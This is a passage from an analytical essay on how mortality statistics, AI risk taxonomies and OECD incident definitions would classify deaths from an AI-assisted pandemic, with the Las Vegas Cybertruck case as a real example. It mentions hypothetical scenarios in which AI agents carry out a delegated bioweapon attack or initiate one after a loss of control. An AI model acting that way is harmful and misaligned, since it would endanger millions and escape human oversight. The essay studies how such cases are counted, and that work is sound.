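|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearm | 15,364 | 27,593 | 1,490 | 44,447 |
| Every other mechanism | 4,798 | 21,231 | – | – |
| All mechanisms | 20,162 | 48,824 | – | – |

Each firearm homicide appears in one cell but counts towards both the 44,447 gun deaths and the 20,162 homicides. Adding those two totals gives 64,609, but that counts 15,364 people twice, so 49,245 people died by gun, homicide or both. Researchers who study guns and researchers who study homicide can each use the total they need without arguing about whether a firearm homicide is a gun death or a homicide.

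The CDC doesn't always put the same dimension first. According to its *Mortality Data*, the matrix emphasises mechanism and treats intent as secondary, while its *Trends in Death Rates for Leading Methods of Injury* sorts deaths by intent and then by method. The choice can change a ranking. In the chart of leading causes, firearm suicide is fourth and firearm homicide fifth, both well behind the 41,241 accidental deaths in road traffic. If the chart grouped all gun deaths together, they would outnumber the traffic deaths, even though each death would still have the same recorded mechanism and intent.

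Recording both mechanism and intent is useful because the mix of intents varies widely between mechanisms. The North Carolina health department's *Death Injuries by Intent North Carolina* lists 4,553 poisoning deaths in 2023, of which 94% were unintentional and four were assaults. Among the 1,817 firearm deaths, 29 were unintentional and 739 were assaults. Policies to prevent murder would therefore prevent almost no poisoning deaths. Outbreak records also need to list intent separately, because the same virus could come from an attack or a laboratory leak.

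A deliberate pandemic would fit easily into such a grid, with the pathogen as the mechanism, but the grid would have no place for AI. If an AI system advised the attackers, its role would be closer to that of a gun dealer or a shooting instructor, and the injury matrix doesn't record those either. Counting AI-assisted pandemics would require a third dimension for what AI contributed.

### The single underlying cause

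The injury grid also classifies each death along two dimensions but uses only its "underlying cause", according to CSTE (2025), the professional body for American state epidemiologists. Gramlich explains that the official statistics use death certificates that identify a single cause of death, so the total for guns leaves out people for whom a gunshot wound was only a contributing factor.

Under the same rule, everyone killed by an AI-assisted pandemic would be recorded as having died of an infectious disease. The statistics would be correct, but they would be the same whether AI's help had been decisive, replaceable or absent.

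Surveillance of drug deaths offers a better model. CSTE notes that it often combines the underlying cause with codes for multiple causes. Officials can then count one death under two drugs if both contributed. They could similarly record a pandemic as biological and list AI as a contributing cause, without deciding which mattered more. But a list of contributing causes doesn't show how much each one contributed, which is most of what people disagree about with AI.

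### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin proposes describing catastrophic AI risks along seven dimensions. He bases this partly on psychiatric diagnosis, where strict categories had failed to capture complicated cases. The table gives his codes for CBRN risk, which includes biological weapons. The last column applies the same definitions to the delegated attack.

| Dimension | What it records | Chin's code for CBRN risk | Delegated attack |
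|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the harm is intentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Whether the risk comes from humans, AI or a combination | Humans | Combination |
| Polarity | Whether one agent or the interaction of several causes the harm | Single-agent | Possibly multi-agent |
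| Linearity | Whether the causal path is direct or involves feedback and cascades | Linear | Linear |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays mostly with those involved in the activity | Internalized | Externalized |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or a knock-on effect | First-order | First-order |

The code "humans" fits an attack in which AI gives people decisive help, but not one in which AI agents choose the methods and place the orders. The scheme has a value for "combination of humans and AI", though Chin doesn't use it for any of the six risks he examines. He codes the entity for cyberattacks as "variable" because AI agents could in theory carry one out entirely by themselves. The case for coding biological attacks differently weakens as people can delegate more of the work to AI.

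The code matters in practice because Chin attaches precautions to each value. For risks that come from humans, he lists only evaluations of what a model can do. An official who looked up a delegated attack under "humans" would miss two highly relevant precautions that he lists for risks that come from AI: ways to make AI agents visible to others and rules for governing them.

Polarity is harder to settle. Chin reserves "multi-agent" for harm that nobody can trace to a single agent. If a group used several hundred AI agents to cause the pandemic it wanted, the harm would still trace back to the group. If the group wanted a small outbreak but the agents' combined actions produced a global one, "multi-agent" would fit better.

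Chin's code for reach seems mistaken, at least for biological weapons. He defines internalized harm as harm that falls mainly on people directly involved in the chain of activity, and he codes environmental damage from data centres as externalized because it affects third parties. Nearly all the victims of a pandemic would be third parties too. He may count an attack's targets as involved in it, but that reading is strained when the victims are several million strangers.

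The seven dimensions also distinguish cases less than one might expect. Chin's example of a sudden loss of control is a superintelligent AI that makes bioweapons, an extreme version of the AI-initiated attack. Chin codes sudden loss of control the same as CBRN risk on five dimensions. It differs only on intent ("variable") and entity ("AI"), which the MIT repository's causal taxonomy already records. The competency dimension is more helpful with the worsened outbreak, because it separates a propagandist whose AI system works well from a health agency whose monitoring system fails.

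Like the other taxonomies, this scheme doesn't record how much difference the AI made, so it would give the same seven codes to decisive help and to help that was available elsewhere.

### What counts as an AI incident

Organisations that keep records of harm from AI also have to decide which events to include. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drafted definitions for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. They define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They specify that "use" includes intentional misuse, so an AI-assisted pandemic could still count if attackers caused it deliberately.

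An incident becomes serious if, for example, somebody dies. A serious incident becomes an "AI disaster" if it disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. The definition sets no numerical threshold, but a pandemic that killed several million people with decisive help from AI would surely qualify. The intergovernmental body's definition is still a draft, and it leaves governments free to decide which incidents to address.

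The word "indirectly" allows for a long causal chain, but the definition doesn't specify whether AI has to be a necessary link. It could therefore cover help from AI that people could have gotten elsewhere, as could the MIT repository's equally broad definition of AI risk. This makes the definition a poor basis for counting deaths due to AI.

Events that could plausibly have led to an incident, including near misses, count as "AI hazards". If a chatbot gave a group useful advice on starting an epidemic but police stopped the group before it caused harm, the plot would count as a hazard rather than an incident.

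OECD's *Name it to tame it* suggests recording a harm's type, severity, geographic scale and reversibility. These dimensions are sensible, but they all describe the harm and not AI's part in it. Two equally deadly pandemics could have identical entries even if only one had depended on AI.

### The Las Vegas explosion

A much smaller event shows how this works with real records. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, fatally shot himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used generative AI, including ChatGPT, to help plan the attack (Fortune, 2025). The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game-changer". He also said it was the first case he knew of on American soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device (MPR News, 2025).

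The AI Incident Database, a public online register, lists the case as *ChatGPT Reportedly Referenced During Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Planning*. Its description says Livelsberger reportedly used ChatGPT to look for "publicly available information". This makes the help sound like something he could have found elsewhere, while the sheriff's remarks make it sound important. Both could be right if ChatGPT saved him time on something he could have managed without it. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reports that experts disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role should raise concerns about the safe use of AI.

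The AI Incident Database lists ChatGPT as an "implicated system". The term suits a case like this because it indicates that AI was involved but leaves open whether the explosion depended on it. Someone counting attacks that AI made possible would still have to find out whether the attacker in each "implicated" entry needed AI.

The AI Incident Database's *Matthew Livelsberger* page dates the incident to 27 December 2024, several days before the explosion. This is most likely when he consulted the chatbot, since the Review-Journal reports that he did so the day before he rented the vehicle. If so, the page dates the use of AI rather than the harm. With a pandemic, those two dates could be years apart, and an annual count would depend on which one the register used. The page also lists Livelsberger among the people harmed. He did die, but a reader who saw only that entry might think someone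 else carried out the attack.

National statistics would presumably count his death as a firearm suicide. That entry would be accurate, but it would leave out the explosion and the chatbot. The two records serve different purposes, and neither could replace the other.

### Seven cases and five tests

The same approach works for the seven test cases. The table below brings together the verdicts from earlier sections.

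| Case | Involvement | But-for cause | Material contribution | AI as agent | Preventable by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided attack | No | No | No | No | No |
| Substitutable help | Yes | No | Yes, if the attackers' plan relied on it | No | No, though monitoring might reveal the plot |
| Decisive help | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, mainly before it publishes the model's weights |
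| Delegated attack | Yes | Only if the group would have failed without AI | Yes | In choosing and carrying out the steps, but not in having the goal | Perhaps |
| AI-initiated attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it acts before losing control |
| Laboratory accident | Yes | Only if the research needed AI | Yes, if the pathogen came from the AI-assisted work | No | Doubtful, because the requests were legitimate |
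| Worsened outbreak | Yes | For the extra deaths, not the outbreak | For the extra deaths | Usually not | Depends on what went wrong |

Decisive help and the AI-initiated attack differ clearly only in the agency column. Someone who calls only the AI-initiated attack an AI catastrophe is therefore relying on agency alone. They may have good reasons, but they can't appeal to causation or to what the developer could have done. Anyone who counts decisive help but not substitutable help has to rely on the but-for test or on preventability, because both kinds of help could qualify as mere involvement or material contribution.

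The laboratory accident and the worsened outbreak have the most conditional entries, partly because their descriptions are less specific. Finding out which version of either case had occurred would be more informative than arguing about the label.

The table has no column for intent because who wanted the harm is given as part of each case. A register of real events would need that column, with "undetermined" as an option, as in the injury statistics.

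### Where a yes or no is still necessary

Recording several facts doesn't remove the need for definitions. Two government departments can split the cost of pandemic safeguards between an AI budget and a biosecurity budget, but someone still has to decide the proportions. Headlines and legal duties are less flexible, because a headline usually has room for only one label, and a developer either has to report an incident within 72 hours or doesn't.

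The number of deaths attributed to mass shootings depends heavily on how the term is defined. Gramlich gives two figures for 2024. Under the FBI's definition of an "active shooter" incident, in which someone tries to kill people in a populated area, 23 people died. The Gun Violence Archive counts any incident in which at least four people are shot, and its figure is 510 deaths, about 22 times as many. Better records of each shooting would let readers recalculate the total using either definition, though they wouldn't show which definition was right. Counts of "AI catastrophes" could easily come to depend on the definition in the same way.

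More dimensions also give coders more to disagree about. Chin acknowledges that his dimensions involve subjective choices. He codes competency for gradual loss of control as "variable" in his discussion but "competent" in his summary. If two coders agreed 90% of the time on each of seven dimensions, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all seven for only 48% of events. Even without "variable", the attributes Chin lists allow 192 combinations, and AI catastrophes will hopefully remain too rare to fill more than a few of them.

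A dimension is useful only if somebody reliably collects the facts for it, and missing information may be a bigger problem than disagreement. Official figures list the intent as undetermined in only 404 of the 44,447 gun deaths in 2024, or about 1%. The type of gun is much less certain. In the FBI's data on gun murders, which police departments supply voluntarily, 42% fall under "other" or "type not stated".

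Chat records would often show whether AI was involved in an attack, but not whether the attack would have happened without it, which is the but-for test. A careful coder might have to write "undetermined" in the but-for column for most real AI-assisted attacks, including the one in Las Vegas.
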